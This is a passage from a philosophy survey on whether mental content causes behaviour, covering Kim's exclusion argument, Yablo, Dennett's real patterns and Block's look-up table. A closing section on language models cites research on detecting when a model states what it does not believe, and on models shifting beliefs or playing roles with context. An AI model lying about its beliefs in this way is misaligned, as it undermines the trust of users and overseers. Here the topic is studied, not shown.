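Robustness is meant to show that explanations by content add something to a description of the mechanism. Shea describes a monkey that has learned to choose whichever of two collections has more objects in it. Activity in its parietal cortex tracks number across many different sights and sounds, and the monkey reaches for the larger collection with many different movements. A step-by-step description from light on the retina to muscle contractions would treat each combination of stimulus and movement as a separate case. Shea's explanation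 groups them together, because each time the monkey represents one collection as larger and picks it. In a rifle, by contrast, the finger moves the trigger, the trigger releases the firing pin and the pin sets off the charge, always in the same way, so calling the pin's movement a message that someone has pulled the trigger would add nothing.

None of this settles whether content causes anything. Shea uses Jackson and Pettit's distinction to claim that content is at least relevant to explanation, but he deliberately stays neutral on whether it is efficacious. He sees no good reason to assume that causation happens only at the most basic physical level. But he says that to show content is efficacious, one would also have to show that generalisations about it support the right counterfactuals and hold up under interventions.

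### Whether content comes too late

Bernache (2025), in *An epiphenomenalist argument against output theories of mental content*, revives the objection about the order of events and directs it at a whole family of theories. Input theories hold that the causes of an inner state fix its content. Bernache's example is Dretske's earlier book of 1981, in which content came from a state's informational origin alone. Input theorists have to explain how the contents of states came to line up with their effects. Output theories, among which Bernache counts Shea's, hold that a state gets its content through its effects, so for them the two line up automatically. The argument against output theories runs:

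1. An inner state has content only because it already plays a certain causal role.
2. If a state has content because of its causal role, its content cannot be among the things that explain that role.
3. So content is a by-product of the processes that produce behaviour, and explains nothing about them.

Frances Egan had made a related objection to Shea in 2020, arguing that the correlations explain the system's success on their own and that calling the states representations is only a convenient gloss. Shea replied that we need representations to understand why some outcomes count as successes. Bernache instead grants that the states really have content but denies that the content does anything. Shea could answer that content is present as soon as the system starts its task, but Bernache replies that the physical processes are already at work by then.

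The argument moves too quickly from how content arises to what it can do afterwards. A footpath across a field exists because people have walked that way. It can't explain those first walks, but it does explain later ones, because it leads other people to walk there too. Similarly, what a state did during training may give it a content, which might then help to explain what the state does next.

But a footpath guides people by its present features, such as flattened grass and bare soil, and a path made by a freak storm would guide them just as well. If Ana's string has its content because of its history, her matching mechanism does not now respond to that content. So the comparison shows that being a product of earlier effects does not make content causally idle, but the argument from duplicates still applies.

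One way to avoid the problem of order is to hold that inner states have content before anything uses them. Robert Cummins and his colleagues argued for this in 2006. In neural network models of learning, training adjusts the connections until the network responds properly to its input patterns. They argued that if those patterns had no content at the start, the early responses would not be errors, and there would be no reason to change the connections in one direction rather than another. Bernache agrees that the early responses count as errors but doubts that this requires content, since we may call a response an error simply because we already regard the network as having a job to do.

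## From 1989: Kim's exclusion argument and the answers to it

Kim's question to Dretske, about what a mental state causes beyond what its physical basis already causes, comes from a more general argument. Norman Malcolm raised the problem in 1968, and from 1989 Kim developed it into the exclusion argument. If a physical event in Ana's brain is enough to make her legs move, her belief seems to contribute nothing to the movement.

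Yablo's *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations* introduces the idea with a boy from a Ray Bradbury novel. Early one morning Douglas climbs to his grandparents' cupola, points at the town and shouts orders. Windows light up, the courthouse clock booms, and he concludes that everyone jumps when he yells. But a turning cogwheel and a swinging clapper had already guaranteed that the clock would boom, so his shouting was irrelevant to it. Physical events in his body likewise guaranteed that his finger would move, so by the same reasoning his decision to point was irrelevant to that movement.

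### The premises

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* presents the difficulty as four claims that are plausible one by one but seem inconsistent together:

1. Some events have mental causes.
2. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
3. Mental causes of behaviour are distinct from physical ones, although the mental supervenes on the physical.
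4. No event has more than one sufficient cause at any one time, unless it is a genuine case of overdetermination.

Philosophers call claim 2 the completeness of physics and claim 4 the exclusion principle. A common defence of completeness appeals to the conservation of energy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that conservation laws do not say what kinds of energy there are, so a special mental energy would not break them if the total stayed the same. Physiology provides better evidence, because researchers have traced many movements back through muscles and nerves without needing a non-physical cause to fill a gap. Completeness is hardly in doubt for a circuit like the two-bit adder.

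An effect is overdetermined when two independent processes are each enough to cause it, as when lightning strikes a house just as somebody drops a lit match in the rubbish. Such coincidences are rare, but people act on their beliefs hundreds of times a day. Kim wrote in 1991 that treating all behaviour as overdetermined "seems absurd" (quoted in *Kim on Causal Exclusion*).

### The two stages of 1998

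Kim gave the argument its best-known form in his book *Mind in a Physical World*. Let M be Ana's belief that there is milk in the fridge, and M* her intention to go to the kitchen. P and P* are the neural properties on which M and M* supervene. Suppose that M causes M*.

Stage one concerns the intention:

1. M* supervenes on P*, so once P* is present M* has to be there too, whatever happened earlier.
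2. There are now two answers to the question of why Ana has the intention. One cites M, and the other cites P*.
3. Both can be right only if M brings about M* by bringing about P*, since the way to produce a supervenient property is to produce its base.

Stage two concerns P*:

1. P* is physical, so by completeness it has a sufficient physical cause, which we can take to be P.
2. M is distinct from P, so P* seems to have two sufficient causes.
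3. P* is not overdetermined, so one of the two must go. Completeness requires P, so it is M that goes.
4. M therefore does not cause P*. Since it could cause M* only by causing P*, it does not cause M* either.

Metapsychology's review of *Mind in a Physical World* quotes Kim as concluding that the causal relations from M to M* and to P* are "only apparent".

Critics have attacked both stages. In *Does Same-Level Causation Entail Downward Causation?*, Campbell denies the tension in stage one between having an earlier cause and having a simultaneous base. The Internet Encyclopedia illustrates the tension with Dr Smith, who is a professor today because her university exists today, not because it gave her tenure two years ago. The example is unconvincing, because the university's existence alone does not make Dr Smith a professor, and the grant of tenure is plainly part of the explanation.

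Ana's walk involves bodily movements, which are physical, so stage two applies to them directly and stage one is not needed. *Review of Kim* explains that supervenience is an additional premise Kim needs for cases where one mental event causes another.

### Physics against syntax

The exclusion argument and the argument from shape both imply that content makes no causal difference, but the exclusion argument does not need the insensitivity premise or any other claim about how the mind works. It applies to pains, to networks without symbols, and to narrow content as much as to broad.

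The exclusion argument also applies to syntax. In one common family of chips, a gate treats any input above about 2 volts as high. Inputs of 3.1 and 3.3 volts are both high, so being high is not the same property as being at 3.1 volts. But 3.1 volts on both wires of an AND gate is sufficient for its output. By the exclusion principle, the wires' being high then causes nothing, and neither does any longer string of high and low wires. The same is true of IN(MILK, FRIDGE) if different patterns of firing could realise it.

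So nobody can use the exclusion argument to show that syntax, rather than content, causes Ana to act. If a realising property excludes whatever it realises, then syntax excludes content, but physical properties also exclude syntax. In that case, the first premise of the argument from shape, that every step happens because of syntactic properties, is false.

A defender of that argument could restate the insensitivity premise in terms of voltages or neurons. But the argument would then give syntax no special role, and it would count as much against a theory like Stich's, whose laws mention only strings, as against one whose laws mention content.

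This does not put content in the clear, because an answer that works for strings may not work for broad content.

### How far the argument spreads

Any property that different physical arrangements can realise faces the same threat, and that includes most of what biologists, geologists and economists study. Fodor found this encouraging, because nobody denies that rivers erode their banks on the grounds that molecules cause all the erosion, so an argument with that consequence must contain a mistake. Other philosophers, including Louise Antony, have replied that the causal powers we attribute to such properties are open to question. Kim added that the central issue was *how* mental properties could make a difference, more than whether they do. Fodor's point is good evidence that the argument contains a mistake, but it does not identify the mistake.

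Block (2003), in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, applied the argument to lower levels. If neural properties exclude mental ones, biochemical properties exclude neural ones, atomic properties exclude biochemical ones, and so on. Block considered it an open question in physics whether there is a lowest level. If there is none, every property loses its causal power to one below it, and arguably nothing causes anything.

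Block imagines a tobacco company's lawyer who argues that, since physicists have not settled whether there is a lowest level, nobody has settled whether cancer ever causes death, and so his clients need not pay. The lawyer is obviously wrong, and Block blames the exclusion principle for the mistake. He concedes that the absence of a lowest level would not prove that there is no causation. But even the claim that only the most basic particles cause anything would be hard to believe.

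Kim had answered that only properties of the same thing compete for causal power. Socrates' pain competes with his own neural properties, so causal power does not drain from large things into their parts. Block granted this but replied that Socrates also has biochemical and atomic properties, so power can still drain from one set of his properties to the next.

Kim also held that causal power stops draining to lower levels wherever a higher property is identical with a lower one. If being water is the same property as being H₂O, then H₂O cannot take any causal power away from water. This would protect beliefs only if they too are identical with something at a lower level.

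### Kim's functional reduction

Like Lewis and Armstrong, Kim identifies many mental properties with whatever physical properties fill their causal roles in a given kind of creature. He relies on an ambiguity in words like "dormitive". The word can mean *having some property that causes sleep*, which is the second-order property that Block's argument about sleeping pills concerned. It can also mean *the property that causes sleep*, which is the pill's chemistry, and nobody doubts that the chemistry has an effect. Similarly, "believing that there is milk in the fridge" would pick out a neural property in Ana, so her walk would have only one cause.

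But different properties fill the role in different creatures. In the Internet Encyclopedia's example, hunger might be a rise in a certain hormone in a person and a quite different condition in a shark. In Kim's view, the concept of hunger applies to both, but they share no property of hunger. He compared "Pains cause anxiety reactions" with "Jade is green", which looks like one law although jade is two different minerals. By the same reasoning, a string written in chalk would share no syntactic property with the same string stored in a chip.

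Block doubts that differences in composition always split a law into several in this way. Diamond and glass have very different structures and break differently, but as long as each stays rigid, the same law of motion governs both, because the law is stated in terms of rigidity rather than crystal structure. If there are laws about beliefs that hold across people with different brains, Kim needs some further reason to say that each is really several laws.

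Functional reduction also does little to show how the content that first raised the problem makes a causal difference. The same neural property fills the role in Ana and in Twin-Ana. Kim preserves the belief's causal power by identifying the belief with that property, but being about milk is not part of what the two women share.

### Yablo's pigeon

Stephen Yablo accepted that the mental and the physical are distinct but denied that they compete as causes. In his best-known example, which Touborg retells, someone has trained a pigeon named Sophie to peck only at red. Sophie sees a scarlet object and pecks. The object's being scarlet was sufficient for the peck, but nobody would conclude that its being red made no difference. Being scarlet is one way of being red, and Yablo proposed that being in a certain neural state is, in much the same sense, one way of having a belief.

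He went on to argue that red is actually the better candidate for the cause, because causes should be proportional to their effects, with neither too much nor too little detail. His test is again screening off, or whether the effect would still have occurred with one candidate and without the other. He also counts a less specific event as "part" of a more specific one, as driving home is part of speeding home. Then c causes e only if:

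- no part of c screens c off from e, and
- c screens off whatever it is part of.

If the object had been red but not scarlet, Sophie would still have pecked, so red screens off scarlet. If it had been coloured but not red, she would not have pecked, so being coloured does not screen off red. Red therefore passes the test that scarlet fails. Similarly, if Ana had held her belief in a slightly different neural form, she would still have gone to the kitchen, so the belief is a better candidate for the cause than the exact neural pattern.

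This works well for syntax. The AND gate would have given the same output at 3.3 volts as at 3.1, so the wires' being high screens off their exact voltage. It is harder to say whether content also screens off the string. Suppose Ana had a second mark for milk, LECHE, and had stored her belief as IN(LECHE, FRIDGE) while her desire remained HAVE(MILK). The content would be the same, but the marks would not match, so she would stay on the sofa. Yablo could reply that in the nearest situation both strings change together, which may be right but is not obvious. The objection at this point is the argument from shape rather than the exclusion argument.

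Two papers deny that the mental and the physical are related as red and scarlet are. *Determination and mental causation* argues that the relation fails on two common accounts of the mental. According to *Crimson brain, red mind* (2008), determinate versions of one property must exclude each other, and none can be a version of more than one general property. Nothing can be scarlet and crimson all over, but it seems one creature could realise the same belief in two ways at once. Yablo's condition on proportionality needs only the looser relation of part to whole, though he mostly proposes, rather than argues, that the mental and the physical are related in that way.

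Proportionality can also rule out ordinary causes. If Ana would have gone to the kitchen for any drink, then her belief that there is something to drink in the fridge screens off her belief that there is milk. On a strict reading, the belief about milk did not cause her walk. Touborg suggests that anyone who makes proportionality necessary for causation should treat it as relative to a domain of events, so that whether something counts as a cause depends on which candidates are under consideration. *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality* concludes that defenders of mental causes should not rely on proportionality at all.

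### Program explanation

Jackson and Pettit did not dispute the exclusion principle, and they granted that only physical properties produce effects. In their terms, a higher property such as the boiling of the water in the flask "programs for" the effect. It ensures the effect without producing it, much as a computer's program ensures a result that the circuits produce. Because only physical properties produce the effect, it is not overdetermined, and content still helps explain it.

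If causal power always passes down to a lower level, then cancer, rivers and strings of symbols are also merely causally relevant, and calling content merely relevant does not single it out. If causal power stops at neurons or voltages, we need a reason why it stops there.

A more serious difficulty is distinguishing a property that ensures an effect from one that only accompanies the effect's cause. Given the position of the lamp, the meeting of Elliot's two shadows also ensures that a hammer is striking an anvil. Boiling is different because it consists in the motion of the molecules, some of which cause the damage. Narrow content might similarly consist in the organisation of Ana's brain, but broad content could not.

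### An effect for each cause

Another reply is that each cause has a separate effect, as with the outline and the depth of the paperweight's dent. Perhaps the neural pattern accounts for the exact movements of Ana's legs, and the belief accounts for those movements being a walk to the kitchen. She could have walked there in many ways, and the belief has no bearing on which foot she put first.

But her exact movements determine whether she walked to the kitchen, so if P produces the movements, it indirectly produces that feature too. The Stanford Encyclopedia therefore says that overdetermination is still a threat. The reply identifies what a belief helps to explain, but the two causes still compete.

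A bolder version holds that mental events cause only other mental events. One problem is that a pain would then cause the belief that one is about to scream but not the scream itself. Stage one of Kim's argument also targets this version, because P* fixes the mental effect as well.

### Harmless overdetermination

If M and P are each sufficient for Ana's walk, perhaps that is no more suspicious than a baseball and its parts both breaking a window. Karen Bennett argued in 2003 that two causes overdetermine an effect only if both of these are true, and not trivially true:

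- If M had occurred without P, the effect would still have occurred.
- If P had occurred without M, the effect would still have occurred.

The match and the lightning pass this test, since either alone would have burned the house down. But many physicalists hold that P necessitates M, so P could not have occurred without M. A counterfactual about an impossible situation is at best trivially true, so the second condition fails, and M and P are not competing causes of the objectionable kind.

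Kim had argued that overdetermination would break the completeness of physics, because if the physical cause had been absent, the mental cause would have had to produce a physical effect by itself. Block answers with an example in which Cain strangles Abel. If the two had eaten the same kinds of food for ten years but from different stocks, their bodies would have been made of different molecules, and Abel would still have died. Similarly, if Ana's exact neural pattern had been absent, a slightly different pattern would probably have realised her belief and moved her legs, so physics would still be complete.

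These replies answer the charge of coincidence, but they do not show that M causes anything, since they would apply equally to a mere by-product that P could not fail to produce. Much depends on what causation is. If causing something means pushing it or transferring energy to it, P already does all of that and Kim has a strong case. But if causation is a matter of causal laws, as Block thinks, causes at different levels do not compete, and laws at several levels can each specify a sufficient cause. A theory that defines causes as things that make a difference when changed also affects the argument.

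### Content outside the head

Bennett's reply requires that P necessitate M, but P does not necessitate M when M has broad content. Twin-Ana has the same neural pattern as Ana without the same belief, and she still walks, so the second counterfactual is true, and not trivially. If Ana would also have walked had a different pattern realised her belief, the first is true as well. Her belief and her neural pattern then meet Bennett's conditions for real overdetermination, and a defender of content can no longer use those conditions to show that the two don't overdetermine her walking.

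If P were enlarged to include Ana's surroundings and history, it would necessitate the belief, but it would no longer be what moves her legs. Figdor notes that the overwhelming majority of writers on the subject have denied that broad content can be a causal power, or have found it hard to see how it could be.

Yablo took up the problem in "Wide Causation" (1997) and reused parts of that paper in *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers*. He wants to show that a desire for water can cause him to reach out, which his twin does too. He does not rely on the reply that they behave differently because he reaches for water and his twin reaches for the other liquid.

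Yablo's proportionality condition forbids only that a cause be screened off by its own parts. This still seems to rule out the desire for water as a cause, because an internal state that the twins share screens it off. The person would still have reached out if he had been in that state without wanting water. Yablo therefore distinguishes "thick" beliefs and desires, which include a particular internal state as a part, from "thin" ones, which a person can have in many different internal ways. He allows that the objection may succeed against thick states. Thin states do not include the internal state as a part, so they can be screened off by it without violating the condition.

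To exclude thin states, a critic would have to require that a cause screen off *every* other candidate and that none screen it off. Yablo calls this superproportionality and argues that hardly anything could satisfy it. Suppose there are n candidates, and that for each pair it is a coin toss whether one screens off the other. He puts the chance that every candidate fails at

(1 − (1/4)ⁿ⁻¹)ⁿ

which is 56 per cent for two candidates and 98 per cent for five. The formula treats the candidates' chances as independent, but they are not, since at most one candidate can pass. The exact figure on his assumptions is 1 − n/4ⁿ⁻¹, or 50 per cent for two, and it is still 98 per cent for five.

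Real candidates are not coin tosses, as Yablo acknowledges by calling these "crude statistics". His comparison with intermediate causes is more persuasive. A nerve signal halfway down Ana's leg also screens off her belief, because once the signal is there her leg will move whatever she believes. Nobody infers from this that her belief had no effect.

Ana's belief is thin if we describe it as the state of believing, in whatever way, that there is milk in the fridge, and the string then doesn't screen it off. If we describe it as the state of having IN(MILK, FRIDGE) stored with that meaning, the string is part of the belief and screens it off. But thin states may predict behaviour badly. If we describe his desire thinly, Oedipus wants to marry his mother, which explains very little of what he does.

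Proportionality is in any case only a necessary condition, so a state that satisfies it need not be a cause. Yablo sketches three ways in which something broad might do better than its internal rivals:

- It may unify them. Yablo gets anxious whenever he believes he is in Paris, and there are too many ways of thinking of oneself as in Paris for any description of his inner states to capture them all.
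- The effect may depend on a match between mind and world. A contestant wins a game show because her beliefs about snack food are mostly correct, and she would have won with different questions and different true beliefs.
- The effect may depend on keeping track of the world. Someone who sees a ball is well placed to go on seeing where it is, which helps her to catch it.

The game show and ball examples concern success, which depends on the world as well as on what is in the head. Ana's getting milk is the same kind of effect, since there must be milk where she believes it is. Her getting off the sofa is not, because she would have got up even if her flatmate had finished the milk. Only the Paris example is relevant to her getting up. A critic can accept that beliefs about Paris have no simple feature in common inside the head and still insist that, on each occasion, one particular inner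 state made Yablo anxious.

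## 1991: Dennett's answer that content is a real pattern in behaviour

Yablo's beliefs about Paris share a content but perhaps no simple feature inside his head. Daniel Dennett thought we should expect this, because on his view having a belief is, roughly, behaving in ways that the belief makes predictable. Content is then a pattern in what Ana does and would do, and nothing in her brain has to have its effects because of what it means.

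### Three ways to predict a machine

Someone playing against a chess computer can predict its next move in three ways, which Dennett called stances. From the physical stance, she calculates the move from the state of the circuits and the laws of physics. From the design stance, she assumes that the machine works as its designers intended and predicts what its program will do. From the intentional stance, she treats it as a rational player that knows the position and wants to win, and asks which move would be best. Only the intentional stance is practical for a player at the board, although it usually rules out no more than about ninety per cent of the legal moves.

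Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, applied all three stances to John Conway's Game of Life, a machine with no hidden parts. It runs on a grid of cells, each on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is on, and any other cell goes off. Anyone who applies that rule can predict every cell without error. But people who watch the grid soon start talking about "gliders", five-cell shapes that move diagonally across it, and "eaters" that destroy them. Predictions about gliders are much quicker to make, but they fail if stray debris gets in the way.

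Streams of gliders can in principle make up a universal Turing machine, which could play chess. William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would take about 10¹³ cells, enough to fill a screen three kilometres wide with millimetre-wide cells. To predict the machine's next chess move from the rule, an observer would have to compute the states of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks. An observer who realised it was playing chess could predict the move just by looking for a good one.

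### A syntactic engine

Nothing in the grid responds to chess, since each cell responds only to its neighbours. Dennett thought that brains don't respond directly to meaning either. He used "semantic engine" in a stronger sense than Haugeland did, for a device that responds directly to what its inputs mean, and he held that no physical thing could do that. He considered the brain a syntactic engine but, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought that a syntactic engine can approximate a semantic one quite well.

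Dennett therefore accepted the insensitivity premise, at least as a claim about what the brain's mechanisms can detect. The approximation is good because evolution and learning have favoured mechanisms that respond to shapes in ways that suit their meanings. Dennett compared the rules of good thinking to the principles of aerodynamics, which a bird's wing conforms to although nothing in the bird represents them.

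The approximation can also fail, as it would if Ana's belief contained the mark LECHE and her desire the mark MILK.

### When a pattern is real

If the brain only approximates a device that responds to meaning, beliefs might be no more than a convenient fiction. Dennett answered by proposing that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every data point, whether or not anyone ever finds that description. He illustrated this with printed frames of 900 dots. A program printed each frame as ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black dots with ten white, and changed some of the dots at random. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, so the pattern in a frame is real if some description of the frame takes fewer.

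A name such as "Frame D" does not count as a short description. A code with a name for every possible frame would need 2⁹⁰⁰ names, and a typical name would be as long as the list.

Suppose that 9 of the 900 dots are wrong. Ten bits can identify any one dot, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so listing the errors takes 90 bits. The rule for the stripes takes perhaps a few dozen more. The whole description is well under 200 bits, so the stripes are a real pattern.

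This simple code soon stops saving anything. At 10 per cent noise there are about 90 errors, and listing them takes 900 bits. A better code exploits the fact that wrong dots are rarer than right ones. If each dot has a probability p of being wrong, the best code for the errors needs on average about

900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] bits

| Noise | Errors expected | Bits to list them one by one | Bits in the best code |
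|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 90 | 73 |
| 10% | 90 | 900 | 422 |
| 25% | 225 | 2,250 | 730 |
| 33% | 297 | 2,970 | 823 |
| 50% | 450 | 4,500 | 900 |

At 33 per cent noise, the stripes still count as real if stating the rule takes fewer than 77 bits. At 50 per cent, the frame is indistinguishable from random dots, so stating the rule only makes the message longer.

James McAllister reads Dennett as requiring a real pattern to be projectable as well as economical, meaning that it must continue to hold in new data. In Dennett's betting example, someone who knows that a frame is striped will win money on the next dot even if the frame is noisy. Dennett remarked that people have got rich by selling the patterns astrologers claim to see, but never by betting on them.

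### Ana's belief as a pattern

In Ana's case the data are her movements, and describing every neuron is the equivalent of listing every dot. The ascription "she wants milk and believes there is some in the fridge" is much shorter. From it we can predict that she will go to the kitchen, open the fridge and not the oven, and take another route if a chair is in the way. A neuron-by-neuron prediction would have to start again for each route and would miss the pattern. Dennett's own example is that anyone can predict that a person will duck when someone throws a brick at him, although nobody could work it out from the photons and neurotransmitters.

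Fodor thought that such a pattern must be a blurred view of a sharper one made up of strings of symbols in the brain. Dennett replied that it might be, but didn't have to be. He produced a second set of stripes by a different method. The computer scattered black dots most thickly around five positions, with no edges anywhere. It then repeatedly placed a window three dots high at random on the frame, each time giving all the dots in the window the majority colour. Fairly clear edges appeared, although nothing in the process specified a stripe.

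Ana's brain might similarly contain no string IN(MILK, FRIDGE), and she could still believe there is milk in the fridge. If having the belief is a matter of the overall pattern in her behaviour, there may be no inner string for the argument from shape to apply to.

The argument from duplicates is harder to avoid. If we ascribe to Ana a belief about milk, we can predict that real milk will end up in her glass, which is not true of Twin-Ana. But we can predict equally well that Ana will get off the sofa if we ascribe to her only the belief that there is some of that white liquid in the fridge. So the pattern in her movements supports ascribing some content to her belief, but not broad content specifically.

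### A tool of prediction or a cause

A critic can grant all this and say that content is only useful for prediction. A falling barometer predicts a storm without causing one.

Dennett denied that his view makes beliefs epiphenomenal. He held that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this sort has found a causal power, which people can test by changing one thing and seeing whether another changes. For example, a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing what passers-by take it to mean will affect the crowd more than changing its colour or typeface. He thought that philosophers who deny that such regularities are causal have a narrow idea of causation, taken from a few examples in physics and chemistry.

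Dennett's claim is too strong if he means that prediction alone is enough, because a barometer predicts storms without causing them. A better test is whether changing one thing changes the other. Forcing the barometer's needle down does not bring on a storm, whereas changing the sign does change the crowd. But the sign works through its readers' brains, so the exclusion argument applies here too. The example does show that the sign's shape alone does not explain the crowd.

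Dennett also compared beliefs to centres of gravity, which are mathematical points. Dretske, who was a realist about centres of gravity, pointed out that the earth pulls on every part of the moon, not just its centre. Still, a lorry may tip over on a bend because its centre of gravity is too high, and lowering the load will make it safer. If content is like that, it is causally relevant in Jackson and Pettit's weaker sense, although it doesn't itself produce behaviour.

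### Baker's appeal to practice

In work published in 1993 and 1995, Lynne Rudder Baker defended the causal role of beliefs without a theory of patterns. She thought philosophers were wrong to start from a theory of what causes must be like and conclude, when beliefs did not fit it, that beliefs might explain nothing. She argued that people rely successfully on explanations by belief every day, and that we have far better evidence for those explanations than for any metaphysical theory. For Baker, successful explanatory practice settles what counts as a cause, and a theory that conflicts with it should be rejected.

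According to Baker, one occurrence causally explains another if, roughly, the second would not have happened without the first and, in those circumstances, the first made the second inevitable. Ana's belief seems to meet this condition on an ordinary evening. LePore and Loewer used a similar counterfactual, but Baker saw no need to ask what in the brain makes it true.

Baker's view faces a difficulty because explanatory practice can be wrong. For centuries doctors explained fevers by an excess of blood. Baker could reply that medicine itself corrected the mistake, since bleeding patients did not cure them, and that her condition requires more than people's willingness to give an explanation. But the doctors were wrong even before anyone found out, so what they counted as an explanation did not determine what caused fevers. Dennett has an advantage here because he gives a reason why explanations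 by belief succeed and astrological ones do not.

### Two interpretations of Ella

Dennett imagined two people, Brown and Jones, who predict what a woman, Ella, will do by ascribing beliefs and desires to her. They agree on most of these beliefs and desires and, over the years, predict equally well. Neither finds a regularity in the other's successes that he could use to improve his own account. On Brown's interpretation Ella will decide to kill herself, and on Jones's she will not. If she does, Jones can attribute his mistake to noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about what she would order for dinner.

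Davidson had compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures in different numbers. Dennett thought the differences could be more substantial. Both patterns might be real, and there might be no further fact about which beliefs Ella really had.

This is awkward for the view that content is a cause. If nothing settles whether Ella intended to die, then nothing settles whether that intention caused her death, although a coroner may have to decide. The difficulty is limited, because both men would agree about simpler cases like Ana's. Dennett also allowed that an interpretation can be plainly wrong, for instance if its defender has to claim that Ella mistook the bullets in the gun for foil-wrapped chocolates.

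*Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a stricter test, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a given pattern. If the pattern is really there, a short program should be able to do the interpreting. The test would count against an interpretation that needed a separate excuse for every failure, but two rival interpretations might both pass.

### Block's look-up table

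Another objection is that something with no beliefs at all could behave in the same way. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), described such a machine:

1. Programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour and keep those in which one party's replies are sensible. They might choose the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.
2. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line.
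3. When the judge replies, the machine searches for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.

The machine would give a sensible answer to whatever the judge typed, but Block said that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". Anyone who attributed beliefs to it could predict its replies as accurately as they could predict Aunt Bertha's, so its behaviour would show the pattern that Dennett treats as belief.

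Block calculated that the table would have to cover 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe, assuming 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words and a hundred sentences in an hour. Dennett replied in the 1980s that such a machine is therefore not a real possibility. *In Support of Behavioral Tests of Intelligence* (2015) likewise argues that no machine could pass Turing's test by memorising its answers.

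The reply fits Dennett's account of patterns. The table is like a list of every dot, because it stores each case separately. Nothing the size of a head could store every case, so a brain that gives sensible replies has to use regularities in what people say and in the world they talk about.

Block answered that the table only has to be logically possible, since he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. He added that anyone who rules the table out because it would need an enormous memory concedes that the inner workings matter. That seems right. Dennett can still hold that a pattern in behaviour is excellent evidence of belief in any system that could actually exist, but it is harder for him to hold that belief is nothing more than such a pattern.

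The table also shows that meaning can explain sensible behaviour without belonging to the thing that behaves. The machine's replies make sense because the programmers chose them for their meaning. In Dretske's terms, the programmers' thoughts were the structuring cause.

### Language models

Dennett's approach has become a common way to ask whether language models have beliefs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explicitly adopts it, holding that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with that belief. Anyone testing a lie detector for models needs to know when a model is saying something it does not believe. The paper warns that a change in context easily alters a model's apparent beliefs, and that models readily treat the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. Ascribing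 a belief to a model may therefore predict its behaviour well in one conversation but poorly in the next, as when noise hides the pattern in Dennett's stripes.

Researchers disagree about how much the stance shows. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that many theories of belief, including Fodor's, allow language agents to have beliefs and desires. These agents use a language model to decide how to act, and they keep their representations in ordinary language. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) holds that if ascribing agency to AI systems is useful, and perhaps indispensable, for explaining what they do, that is at least good evidence that they are agents. It recognises that a language model may give different users inconsistent answers, which would be evidence against its having stable beliefs. By contrast, *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that people instinctively attribute minds to anything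 that converses with them, and that this instinct misleads them about systems that repeat word patterns common in the training data.

People attribute beliefs to language models by instinct. This does not show that the attributions are false, but it means that how natural they seem is no evidence for them. Dennett's criterion is whether they predict new behaviour better than simpler descriptions do, in contexts that the predictor did not choose to suit the attributions.

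Block's table is a poor model of language models. Even a trillion stored numbers could not hold 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, so a language model has to generate most of its replies. But Block also described a hybrid that combines a modest store of conversations with a bag of tricks, like those of the 1966 program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. The hybrid might do as well in an hour's test as most people, who get bored and lose track of the conversation. We can't tell from the number of parameters how far a language model resembles that hybrid.

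## From 2003: testing causes by intervention

Dennett held that people can test for a causal power by changing one thing and seeing whether another changes. James Woodward built a theory of causation on this idea in his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*. Roughly, X is causally relevant to Y if someone could change Y by intervening on X while holding the other relevant factors fixed. On this theory, called interventionism, the dispute over content becomes a question about experiments, including some that nobody could carry out.

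Woodward first defines causation relative to a set of variables. X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y or its probability with every other variable in the set fixed at some value. If X affects Y through intermediate steps, only the variables that are not on the route from X to Y stay fixed. X is a cause of Y without qualification if it passes this test relative to at least one set.

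Weslake (2024), in *Exclusion Excluded*, explains the definitions with a small system of equations, which we can adapt to Ana. Suppose she believes there is milk in the fridge if she saw a carton at breakfast, and goes to the kitchen if she has that belief or if the kettle whistles:

Belief := Carton

Walk := Belief or Kettle

She saw the carton this morning, and this evening the kettle is silent. If we keep the kettle silent but prevent her from seeing the carton, she does not walk, so seeing the carton was an actual cause of her walk. If we keep her belief as it is and make the kettle whistle, she still walks, so the kettle's silence made no difference this evening. The kettle is nevertheless a cause of walking in general, because it would make a difference on an evening when she lacked the belief.

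### What counts as an intervention

Woodward sets four conditions on an intervention I that changes X to find out whether X affects Y. The conditions describe a well-run trial, such as one in which a coin toss determines who gets a sleeping pill.

1. I causes X. The toss affects who takes the pill.
2. I overrides the other causes of X. Nobody in the trial can take the pill, or refuse it, because of how tired they feel.
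3. I affects Y only through X. The nurses do not dim the lights just for the people who got the pill.
4. I is statistically independent of the causes of Y that act by routes bypassing X. Heads does not come up more often for people who are already exhausted.

Forcing down a barometer's needle can meet these conditions. A fall in air pressure also moves the needle, but it is not an intervention on the needle because it can cause a storm independently of the needle.

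The definitions are circular, since Woodward defines causes in terms of interventions and interventions in terms of causes. He accepts this and denies that the circle is vicious, though some critics are not convinced. To test whether the pill works, we need to know how coin tosses and dim lights affect sleep, but not how the pill does.

### An impossible experiment

LePore and Loewer's critics wanted to take away the content of Ana's belief, keep her brain the same and ask whether she would still walk. In 2007 Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober objected that if a mental state supervenes on the brain, this experiment is impossible, because nobody could have the neural pattern without the belief.

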